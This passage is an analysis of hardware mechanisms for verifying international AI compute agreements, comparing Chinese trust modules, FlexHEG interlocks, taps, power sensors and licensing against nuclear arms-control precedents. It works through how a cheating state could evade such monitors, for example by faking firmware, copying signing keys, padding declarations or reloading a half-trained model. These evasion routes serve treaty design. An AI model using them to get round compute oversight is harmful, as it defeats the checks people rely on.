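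Much of this had not been built by 2025, although a prototype that measured power at high resolution already existed. Petrie and Aarne proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with deployment in two to four years if the parts were easy to fit to existing hardware. They estimated that if manufacturers had to build the parts into new accelerators, these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older chips in frontier AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats international trust in the devices as a separate prerequisite, so the technology alone would not be sufficient.

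### Taps, sensors and licences

A network tap does part of an interlock's job. It copies a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, so that the verifier can check it against what the prover declared. It has to sample because the data from a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Tapping the links between individual chips is harder, since Nvidia's connections are proprietary and the memory comes in the same package as the chip.

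Taps also need readable data, so the prover would have to leave its traffic unencrypted or share the keys under controlled conditions. Even then, Baker and colleagues consider confirming from the samples that a cluster ran only the declared program to be an unsolved problem.

Power sensors are simpler and reveal less about the prover's secrets. They can show when an accelerator was active and roughly how hard it was working. But a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical capacity, and power consumption does not translate neatly into a number of operations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from November 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could classify a state's work if it were trying to disguise it. They think the readings would be more useful if the verifier had temporary access to the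 code and could learn what readings each kind of work produces.

Offline licensing controls whether a chip may run. The chip's firmware periodically requires a signed licence, and the chip stops or slows down without one. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The scheme reveals little about what the chip is computing unless the issuer demands evidence before granting a licence. If the licence check runs in the accelerator's own firmware, it also depends on the accelerator's security features, which separate devices are meant to avoid relying on.

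| Device | Separate processor? | Starts first? | Sees software? | Sees chip-to-chip traffic? | Can halt? | Reports to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPCM | Yes, in most forms | Yes, before the host processor | Firmware directly, and much of the rest through agents | No, in known products | Yes, if the policy allows it | The trusted management centre |
| FlexHEG with an interlock | Yes, though it may share a chip with the accelerator | It must be running before data can reach the accelerator | Instructions and data entering the accelerator | Yes, on the links it controls | Optional | The owner, who can pass a certificate to the verifier |
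| Network tap | Yes | No | Only code that crosses the link | Yes, as a sample | No | The verifier, after analysis on secure chips |
| Power sensor | Yes, but it may be very simple | No | No | No | No | The verifier, perhaps through inspections on site |
| Offline licensing | No, in its firmware form | It runs from the accelerator's firmware | Not by itself | No | Yes | Whoever issues the licences |

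FlexHEG has the most in common with the TPCM, since both use a separate processor that can inspect a machine and stop it. However, the TPCM monitors the host's software, while flexHEG's guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work. A TPCM that controlled the server's network card as well as its start-up would be much closer to flexHEG.

### A cluster of 1,024 accelerators

The difference matters most when a prover breaks the rules with approved software. Suppose a cluster has 128 servers, each with one TPCM and eight accelerators, for a total of 1,024 accelerators. Each accelerator can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about half the figure that Petrie and Aarne give for an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic. Training uses half of that capacity.

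The prover declares that the cluster spent 30 days fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data), using 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The fine-tuning actually took about four days, and the prover spent the other 26 training a new model larger than the agreement allowed. Both runs used the same operating system, drivers and training program, and differed only in their starting weights, data, settings and length.

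All 128 TPCMs report the expected hashes. If the agents supplied accurate data, the verifier learns that the servers started with approved firmware and ran only approved programs on their main processors. Baker and colleagues worry about doctored training code that appears to train a model but copies in weights from elsewhere. An approved training program would make this harder.

But the same hashes would appear if the prover had only done the fine-tuning. Each TPCM monitors only its own server, so the 128 reports cannot show whether the servers did 128 small jobs or one large one. The verifier could have the modules hash the settings and starting weights too. That might catch a careless prover, but the program could load other weights over the network later, and there is no baseline value for a model that nobody has declared.

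#### Counting chip-hours

Power sensors could show that all the accelerators were busy for the whole 30 days, a total of 1,024 × 24 × 30 = 737,280 chip-hours. The verifier can then work out how many of these the declared run explains, using a formula from Baker and colleagues:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The peak is 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour and the utilisation is 0.5, so the fine-tuning accounts for 100,000 chip-hours. That leaves 637,280 chip-hours, or 86% of the total, which is enough for another 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The verifier therefore knows that the declaration is incomplete, though not what the accelerators were doing in that time.

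The prover might reply that its engineers had used the chips inefficiently. At a utilisation of 10%, the same fine-tuning would account for 500,000 chip-hours, and at about 7% it would account for all the chip-hours in question. The verifier therefore has to assume that the prover used its chips efficiently, and could falsely accuse an honest but inefficient operator. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator become more efficient, with compensation if necessary.

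A dishonest prover could also pad the declaration, such as by claiming to have done the fine-tuning several times. To check for this, the verifier could ask for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. It would pick random pairs of consecutive checkpoints and rerun the training between them on a secure cluster that both sides trust. If the results did not roughly match, the declared run probably did not happen as described. Matching results would be good evidence but not proof, because Baker and colleagues cannot rule out new ways of faking a record.

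#### Following the traffic

Taps or interlocks on the network could show that all 128 servers were exchanging data throughout the month. This would expose a prover who claimed to be running many small, unrelated jobs. This evidence alone would not distinguish fine-tuning from training a new model, because the accelerators share gradients (the corrections they make to the model's weights) in both cases.

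Petrie and Aarne describe a method for counting the operations behind a particular result. Each interlock keeps a log of how many operations each accelerator has contributed, and sends this log before it sends any data. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are missing from its own log. For accelerators already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. For 1,024 accelerators, the log would take up only about 30 kilobytes.

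If the cluster restarted between the two runs, the new model's certificate would show about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, six times the count for the declared fine-tuning. The prover could try to hide this by saving the half-trained model, restarting the count and reloading the model as if it were ordinary outside data. Loading a model would look normal because fine-tuning always starts from an existing one.

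To prevent this, the interlock could log a hash of everything that enters the cluster, and an auditor could later ask where the data came from. Alternatively, the interlock could delay outside data. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, the device stops any run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and delays outside data by three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10<sup>27</sup> in stages would then need at least 30 months.

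#### Limiting the connections

Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to anything else. Such a group could answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently exchange gradients with other groups. Engineers could probably set up such limits with small changes to existing technology, and the verifier would not need to see any code.

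The example cluster would become eight groups of 16 servers. A single group would need about seven months for the forbidden run instead of 26 days. The limit would slow large fine-tuning jobs too, so it is best suited to clusters that a prover has declared for running finished models. New distributed training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit.

### Should the module be able to halt the machine?

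A monitor can be useful without being able to stop anything. Taps and sensors only observe, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* makes enforcement optional. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four include separate monitoring devices and four include kill switches, but only two include both.

The main argument for letting a device halt a run is that detection may come too late. By the time the verifier has found 637,280 missing chip-hours, the forbidden model already exists and the prover can copy it. A device that stopped the run at an agreed number of operations would prevent this. It would also make promises about the future more credible, because the owner could not simply change its mind.

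Halting could also help with hidden data centres, where a monitor that only observes is of no use. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover could do little to violate the rules secretly with chips that refuse to break them, wherever it put the chips. But the verifier would first have to find the chip factories and make sure that new chips had the lock, and older chips without it would remain a problem.

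A state able to switch off a rival's data centres could use this power in an unrelated dispute or a war, and few governments would accept that risk for computers their companies and public services depended on. A false alarm from a monitor that can halt computation also does more harm than one from a monitor that only observes, because it stops the work of 1,024 accelerators instead of leading to an inquiry. If the device also has a tamper response, a faulty sensor could destroy expensive hardware.

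Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse. Licences need more care, because if each renewal required several approvals, a few states could shut down a rival's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne consider a guaranteed minimum, under which the chips could always run at reduced speed whatever the other parties decided. However, nobody could then fix a security flaw in that minimum version without the owner's cooperation.

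Baker and colleagues also describe a form of offline licensing that gives the verifier "visibility but not veto power". Some of the prover's chips issue all the licences, and the verifier monitors every message to and from them. The verifier would find out if a hidden data centre requested a licence, but it could not refuse the request. The prover would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case somebody sabotaged the first set.

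The case for a built-in power to halt is fairly weak for data centres that the verifier already knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if all the chips are in monitored facilities, the operator can cut the electricity to a whole site from one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. This is slower than an automatic halt, but it leaves the decision with people and gives no foreign party a remote switch.

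The TPCM could fit this arrangement. Its power to halt already belongs to whoever runs the trusted management centre, so China could keep that power and give the verifier only the module's reports. The verifier would still need signals from the accelerators and the network, because the TPCM's existing reports would not have revealed the forbidden run.

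## Can a monitor controlled by the inspected state convince the other side?

A treaty monitor would have to report on a computer's owner to a rival, whereas a TPCM reports to a management centre that the owner, or the owner's government, controls. If China controlled the modules in its own data centres, it would have little reason to fear that they were spying for another country or could sabotage its computers, but that control would also make it hard for another country to believe their reports.

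A prover in control of the module could cheat without breaking any of its protections. Suppose an agreement allows only approved training programs, and the prover wants to run a forbidden one. It could:

- add the forbidden program's hash to the baselines, so that the module passes it
- install module firmware that reports a pass whatever the host is running
- copy the module's signing key and write the reports on another computer

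All of these would give the verifier a validly signed report. Changing the baselines would fail if the module sent the hashes themselves and the verifier compared them with its own list, but false firmware and a copied key have no such easy remedy.

A clean report is evidence of compliance only if a cheating prover would have had trouble producing it. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance of cheating, and an honest prover always sends a clean report. If a cheat could always send one too, the verifier should still put the chance at 20% after receiving it. If a cheat could manage it only 5% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%:

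(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.012

Reports from a domestically controlled module still have some value. They commit the prover to a specific account, which power sensor readings or a whistleblower might later contradict. The prover would also need engineers to falsify the reports, and any of those engineers might reveal the deception.

Arms-control specialists have worked on the same problem with instruments that measure nuclear warheads. The inspected state checks that an instrument reveals no secrets ("certification"), and the inspecting state checks that its results are true ("authentication"). *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes either check as fairly straightforward by itself. Doing both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. Chinese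 specialists have probably encountered this distinction, since Marleau presented it in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (2015) at an arms-control meeting in Beijing.

### Four ways to divide control

The prover or the verifier could make the module, each side could supply its own, or the two could agree on a design that either may build. The table shows what each arrangement would mean for a TPCM-like monitor. The prover can always cut the electricity to its own machines, so the last column covers only the module's ability to halt them.

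| Arrangement | Who holds the keys, baselines and updates | What the prover could fake | What the verifier could fake | Who could halt the host through the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the prover | The prover, though the verifier can keep its own list of baselines | Any report | Very little | The prover |
| Made by the verifier | The verifier | The data that reach the module | A report of a violation that never happened | The verifier |
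| One module from each side | Each side, for its own module | Its own module's reports, and the data that reach both | Its own module's reports | The prover alone, if the verifier's module only observes |
| Jointly vetted design, made by either | Each module generates its own key, and both sides approve baselines and updates | Reports from any modules it secretly alters, and the data that reach the rest | Reports from any modules it secretly alters | Both sides together, or nobody, as they agree |

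A module made by the inspected state is closest to the Chinese doctrine and easiest for that state to accept, but a clean report from it gives the other side the least assurance.

If the verifier makes the module, it can trust the keys and the firmware, but the prover must let a rival's computer read the memory of its servers, which may hold the weights of its best models. The Chinese objections to foreign-made TPMs would apply more strongly to this module, which might also have a hidden function for shutting the servers down.

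The verifier could not fully rely on its own module either, because the prover would physically possess it. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on chips that check their firmware's signature at start-up. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check. A chip without protection against this may accept the attacker's firmware.

#### A module from each side

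If each server has two modules, one from each side, the verifier's module could still spy. To limit what it could leak, the prover's module would have to control the only way out and pass on only short, fixed-length reports at fixed times. If the verifier's module could send 32 bytes a minute, it would need almost 60,000 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. But 32 bytes is enough for a typical encryption key, and someone with the key might be able to read stolen files or intercepted traffic. The prover would therefore have to keep important keys where the verifier's module could not read them.

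If the two modules disagreed, both sides would know something was wrong but not which module was at fault. The agreement would therefore need a procedure for examining the server.

The American paper *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes an instrument for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead. The inspected state supplies the hardware that processes the secret measurements, and the inspectors supply the firmware that runs on it. Each side also brings its own hardware to receive the result, and the result contains nothing secret.

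A TPCM built this way would be a Chinese chip running the verifier's code, and China could read that code before allowing it into the data centre. China would know that the chip had no foreign transmitter. The verifier would know what the code was supposed to do, but the chip might still run it incorrectly or leak the signing key to the chip's makers.

#### A jointly vetted design

MacArthur and colleagues prefer that both sides develop the device together and receive identical reference copies. Neither side may include a "black box", a part the other does not fully understand. The device should be simple, do nothing beyond its task, and come with documentation complete enough for an independent party to build another. These rules would be hard to meet with a TPCM that has a full operating system and a trusted management centre, and much easier to meet with a small module that only measures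 and reports.

The designers could start from an open RISC-V processor design, although Chinese cryptography law might affect their choice of algorithms. Huawei already supports several trusted computing standards on one hardware platform, so the two countries may not need entirely different boards.

If both sides must sign new firmware, neither can secretly change what the module does, but either can block the repair of a security flaw. The inspected state might then have to choose between running a module with a known weakness and switching it off.

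MacArthur and colleagues offer two reasons to expect reasonable behaviour. Either side can veto a design it dislikes, and most such treaties are reciprocal, so a state that abuses its position as the inspected party will soon be the inspector. Reciprocity would apply to an agreement between China and the United States, since both have large AI data centres. The argument assumes that both sides want the agreement to succeed. MacArthur and colleagues explicitly leave aside the case where one does not.

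### Sharing equipment with the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It designs and builds most of its own instruments. But modern nuclear plants are large and automated, and their operators often have similar equipment. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, point out that the agency also has a legal duty to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. It therefore sometimes shares equipment with the operator or the state.

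The conditions are strict. According to Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, one of the agency's deputy directors general must approve each arrangement, and specialists must look for weaknesses in the system as the parties will actually use it. The rules include the following:

- The equipment stays under seal, and the operator may not open it unless the agency is present.
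- The agency approves and installs all upgrades and software patches.
- The equipment signs its data before anybody outside the sealed enclosure could change them.
- The operator does not see the data until it has declared how much material it has.

The delay in sharing data matters because every measurement has some error, and an operator who already knew the readings could adjust its declaration to exploit that error. An AI prover that saw the power readings first could do the same. In the earlier example of 1,024 accelerators, it could claim just enough inefficiency to account for all the missing chip-hours.

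The agency assumes that its adversary has the resources of a state, knows everything about the equipment except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make an exact counterfeit of a damaged enclosure. Tolk and Zendel acknowledge that partners find this frustrating and ask why the agency does not trust them. They answer that the trust these partners want would often let the partners alter the equipment or the data. They also say that "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether a state has ever tampered with equipment that lacks these protections.

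Sealing everything can be expensive. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant with long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised their signals. The plant later had to add several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit around the cables, with sealed junction boxes. Signing the data close to the sensors would have made much of this unnecessary. Securely signed data can travel over unprotected cables, and in at least one installation they cross the inspected state's own network and are stored on its computers.

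An inspector can also copy the signal from an instrument that the operator owns. Finch and colleagues describe a device that sits as close to the operator's sensor as possible and gives inspectors an authenticated copy of every byte without disturbing the plant. Engineers have tested it at Springfields in Britain. A verifier could attach something similar to the power sensors in a Chinese server and leave the rest of the TPCM alone. But it would have to check the sensors themselves, because authenticating the data does not show that the readings are accurate.

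*Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* reports that the agency, the state and the operator of the Japanese plant studied splitting the signals from the operator's instruments so that inspectors could use them too. *Collaboration between IAEA, Japan State Authorities and JNFL* describes the plant's inspection system as a success and says the parties could not have agreed on it without close collaboration. Chew, Nakajima and colleagues write that at a fuel plant on the same site, the agency, a Japanese government office or the operator will own and maintain each inspection system.

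These arrangements show that an inspectorate can rely on equipment owned by the inspected party. It can do so because it controls the seals, the software and access to the equipment. The Chinese doctrine reserves that control for the home state. Japan was also dealing with an international agency, not a rival government. A Chinese company could own the modules on similar terms only if China let an outside body decide when they could be opened or updated.

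### A Russian device for Russian plutonium

The Trilateral Initiative is a closer precedent because the inspected state built the monitor, and the monitor had to measure something secret. In 1996 the IAEA, the United States and Russia began to study how the agency could monitor material from nuclear weapons. An ordinary radiation detector would have revealed too much about the weapons, so the parties worked on an "information barrier", which lets the detector take full measurements but releases only an agreed result.

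Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the specification for one such instrument, called AVNG. It would answer yes or no to three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?
3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

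The barrier consisted mostly of simple hardware. Shielding would stop stray signals. The programs would be in read-only memory, and the secret data would be in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone tried to get inside during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" would cut the power, erasing the data.

A yes-or-no answer protects secrets well but gives an inspector almost no evidence of whether the instrument is working. The designers therefore added an open mode for non-secret material, in which inspectors could see all the measurements. But a rigged instrument might measure correctly in open mode and give false answers in secret mode. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls a feature that allows this a "hidden switch" and warns that performance tests will not find it.

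The Russian version dealt with this by using two computers. The control computer had access to the instrument's mode, while the measurement computer did the same work in either mode. Data could pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back, so the measurement computer could not get the mode from the rest of the instrument. A malicious program might still have identified the test samples by their radiation.

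#### The demonstration in 2009

Smith reports in *AVNG* that VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, built the instrument with American funding. VNIIEF demonstrated it to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers had helped develop the specifications, but they could not enter the secure area where the instrument stood. They sat in a conference room with a telephone and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's measurements.

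*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) explains how the observers checked that the video was genuine. They asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, noted the time, and later looked for the wave in the video. They also handed over objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which then had to appear in that day's video. To test the instrument, they chose which plutonium sample to measure next and once asked for a calibration with an empty container. The instrument's results were consistent with their choices.

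The samples had known properties, since a Russian plant had made them and American specialists had reviewed data from the acceptance tests. Seals on the containers helped show that these were the same samples. Thron and colleagues say that the demonstration increased the observers' confidence, but that such methods generally cannot provide certainty and have to be used in layers.

An AI monitor could use the same idea. The verifier could supply a harmless training job whose code, data and length it fully knew, and the module would report on that job in full. The verifier could then check the readings before the module went back to reporting only a verdict on secret work. The test job should be indistinguishable from other jobs to the module, but this would be hard to arrange if the prover controlled the scheduling.

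An early problem with the instrument would probably recur with AI monitors too. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where engineers had no diagnostic information and spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the inspected state read error codes on a private display, using a one-way connection to prevent interference. With thousands of AI monitors, some would fail every week, and the verifier would need to tell ordinary faults from attempts to hide something.

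The Initiative did worse politically than technically. It ended in 2002, leaving a model agreement that Shea and Rockwood (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, thought could still serve as a basis for later ones. Shea recalls that elections had changed the leadership in both countries, and that the new administrations decided to end the effort and call it a success. The Russian instrument was not ready until seven years after the programme it was meant for had closed.

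It also had an easier task than a monitor in a data centre would have. It measured one container at a time while people watched, and its programs did not change. A TPCM would have to run unattended for months and receive updates, while the prover used the machine for work that changed every day.

### Stations that the host country runs

The network built to detect nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies more heavily on the inspected states. The treaty has not entered into force, but most of the network is working. Institutions in the host countries operate the stations, which sign their data and send them to an international centre in Vienna. A host that altered signed data would invalidate the signature.

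The signature cannot make a host keep transmitting. In August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending data soon after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site. Outsiders could see the gap and became more suspicious, but seeing it did not give them the missing measurements. An AI agreement could treat a gap in a module's reports as a reason for an inspection.

A large underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the host country, so seismic stations in other countries can check what the host's own stations report. A monitor inside a data centre would lack this outside check, because a training run produces no comparable signal abroad.

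### Choosing modules at random and taking them apart

If the prover makes the modules, the verifier can still take some of them away and examine them. MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives each side a private inspection without letting either one interfere with the device in use:

1. The two sides develop the device together.
2. The inspected state checks several copies in private and satisfies itself that they will not leak secrets.
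3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for use, and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals.
4. The inspectors examine the copies they took home as thoroughly as they like.
5. Both sides test the chosen device on site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The inspected state does not know which copy the inspectors will take home, so altering any of them risks detection. Tolk says that examining a device often destroys it, and that the sample should never go back into use. He recommends inspecting the parts by eye, X-ray and microscope, and comparing them with a "golden copy" from a trusted source. He also suggests buying ordinary parts anonymously, so that an adversary cannot send the inspectors special ones.

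For a large number of modules, the verifier can use the formula that Cankaya and colleagues applied to data records, although here each check may destroy a piece of hardware. If the prover has altered a fraction *f* of the modules, each one chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*, so examining *n* of them gives:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the examination recognises only a fraction *c* of the altered modules it sees, *cf* replaces *f*.

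| Share of modules altered | Modules examined | Share of altered modules the examination recognises | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | All | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | Half | 78% |
| 0.1% | 300 | All | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | All | 95% |

The size of the violation affects how many modules the prover has to alter. The forbidden run in the earlier example used 128 servers, so if each server's module could detect the run, the prover would have to alter all 128 modules. In a country with 12,800 monitored servers, that is 1% of the modules, and a sample of 300 would probably include at least one altered module. In a country with 128,000 monitored servers, it is 0.1%, and the same sample would probably include none. The verifier would then need to sample about 3,000 modules for the same confidence.

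Sampling therefore works best against large violations. It would do little to stop a prover that needed to alter only one module. If one module in a cluster of 128 were altered, the verifier would have to take apart 64 for an even chance of finding it.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier chooses modules at random and receives the ones it chose. If the prover had a few hours between selection and collection, it could replace an altered module with a sound one. Inspectors would need to seal each module as soon as they selected it and track it until it reached their laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that people often invoke random selection without understanding how it would work in practice.

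The figure of 78% is probably too optimistic for a contest between states. It assumes that an examiner who misses the alteration in one module has an independent chance of noticing it in the next. But a prover would probably make the same alteration in every module and choose one that is hard to see. If there were a 50% chance that the laboratory's methods could reveal this alteration, the chance of detection would be half of 95%, or about 48%, and examining more modules could never raise it above 50%. It is quite uncertain whether those methods would work, since Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip against its published design among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

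### What tear-down cannot settle

The timing of the examination is also a problem. Tolk says inspectors cannot take an instrument away once it has measured something secret, because it might still contain the secret. The same would apply to a TPCM that had read the memory of a server training a valuable model. Inspectors would mostly have to take their samples before installation, so the prover could tamper with the remaining modules afterwards. A module that kept nothing when the power was off, like the Trilateral instrument, might be safe to release later, but a TPCM has to store its keys, policies and baselines somewhere.

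A firmware update could also invalidate the examination. The verifier may establish that 300 modules contained firmware that reported accurately in January, but a new version in March could make all the others report false data. Tolk describes a cryptographic check that compares a device's software with a trusted copy, often without opening the enclosure. This check needs something in the device that the new firmware cannot influence, or the firmware could return the expected answer. The IAEA avoids much of the problem by installing updates itself, sometimes remotely if the operator agrees. For an AI monitor, the hardware could reject any update without both sides' signatures, and examiners could at least confirm that the sampled modules enforced this rule.

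Secret keys are harder to check because copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. If the manufacturer kept a list of the keys, the prover could use it to sign false reports elsewhere, even if every module matched the golden copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar point about chips that prove their location, since anyone who extracts a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Each module could generate its own key after installation, but if its random number generator were weak, the generator's designer might be able to predict the key. Both sides could contribute secret random numbers to the key, so that neither could predict it alone.

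Tear-down also cannot reveal a flaw that both sides missed in the approved design, because every module built correctly to that design would have it. The side that noticed the flaw first could exploit it in all of them.

Finally, even a module that works as designed can receive false data from the agents in the host's operating system, which the prover controls. The laboratory would find nothing wrong with the module, because the false data would come from the server. The verifier would also have to examine some of the servers, or use readings that do not pass through the host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for technology that is not ready. A state that insisted on making and controlling its own modules might therefore have to admit more foreign inspectors.

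## Does Chinese endorsement at home make such a monitor acceptable in an agreement?

No published source, in English or Chinese, seems to propose the TPCM as a model for a treaty monitor. The case for it is an inference from what China does at home:

1. China accepts a separate module that watches its computers and can halt them.
2. China therefore cannot object in principle to a monitor of that form.
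3. A treaty monitor of that form would therefore be easier for China to accept.

China's acceptance is real, though weaker than it sounds. A Chinese negotiator could truthfully say that the state encourages such modules without requiring them.

It is harder to argue that because China accepts such monitors at home, it has no objection to them in principle. The doctrine endorses more than the monitor's design: Shen's list of China's contributions also includes Chinese cryptography and a controllable chip. China could therefore accept a monitor it controls and refuse one controlled by a competitor without being inconsistent.

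If a Chinese body will control the module, China's endorsement of such monitors at home is a reason to expect it to accept one in an agreement. But the other side would then have little reason to believe the monitor's reports.

The two sides could divide control, however. A Chinese body could keep the power to read the host's memory and to halt the host. The verifier would mainly need reports that China could not forge and a veto over new firmware. Chinese doctrine has no precedent for either, so China's endorsement covers much of the engineering but not the features that a security module would need to serve as a treaty monitor.

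The conclusion is still partly true. Chinese negotiators could hardly claim that starting a module before the processor is unworkable, since Huawei advertises servers that do this. Chinese laboratories also have engineers who understand the design and could examine someone else's version.

The design's Chinese origin may also help, because Chinese critics would find it harder to dismiss a monitor as an American rule if it followed a Chinese standard. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then spread them to the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a bid to set global norms.

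But familiarity could also increase suspicion. Engineers who know what a TPCM can do to its host know what a foreign one could do.

### The H20 affair

The best recent test of the argument is a dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company designed for China to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either function.

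Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should not have them, because a built-in kill switch would help hackers. He rejected a comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, since those are optional software that the user controls.

The regulator does not appear to have published any findings since. In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

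Chinese standards recommend similar functions in a Chinese module, the TPCM, but the mere possibility that an American chip had them led to a summons. A monitor's form is evidently not enough to make it acceptable.

The affair is weaker evidence of how China would treat a monitor it had negotiated. The alleged functions were secret and would have helped the United States enforce its own export controls, whereas a treaty monitor would be declared and would apply to both sides. China also had industrial reasons to steer buyers towards domestic chips, and had barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure in 2023, so it may have feared the chip itself less than the summons suggests.

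China has accepted foreign monitoring under other treaties. It has been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and international inspectors visit its chemical plants under the same rules that apply to the other members. However, a device that reads a server's memory all year has much more access than an inspector who visits a plant for a few days.

The Cyberspace Administration would probably also have a say over a treaty monitor's reports. Chinese companies need to pass its security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and a record of what a large AI data centre had computed might well qualify. A treaty could provide an exception, but the regulator would presumably help decide its scope.

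### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal that prompted the summons was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the White House added its support in July, calling for the government to explore location checks on AI chips. The Chinese regulator issued the summons about a week later.

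The bill does not say how manufacturers should track their chips. One popular method uses servers at known locations:

1. A server sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip replies with a message that proves its identity cryptographically.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

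maximum distance = (300,000 km/s × 0.01 s) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A slower reply does not show that the chip has moved, because the network may simply have been busy.

This is a simple form of remote attestation, in which the chip reports its location to a foreign party but not what it is computing, so it is far less intrusive than a treaty monitor would be. But the bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that a later rule would require the chip to report more than its location.

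The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill. In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

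Under the version Eastland describes, the Commerce Department would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Nvidia has since changed its position. It belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. Those companies no longer have the choice over using the feature that Reber had pointed to in 2025. Chinese officials who suspected in 2025 that optional tracking could become compulsory now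 have an example to cite.

Washington would in any case learn less and less about Chinese computing by tracking American chips. Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres are now close to zero. To monitor clusters of Huawei chips, a verifier would need a device that China had agreed to install, or readings from outside the chips.

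### Testing chips on American soil

The H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, led to a similar dispute over who handled the hardware. The US government decided in December 2025 to allow sales to China. Rules from January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and the seller to pay the government a share of the revenue. Fudan University says these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors.

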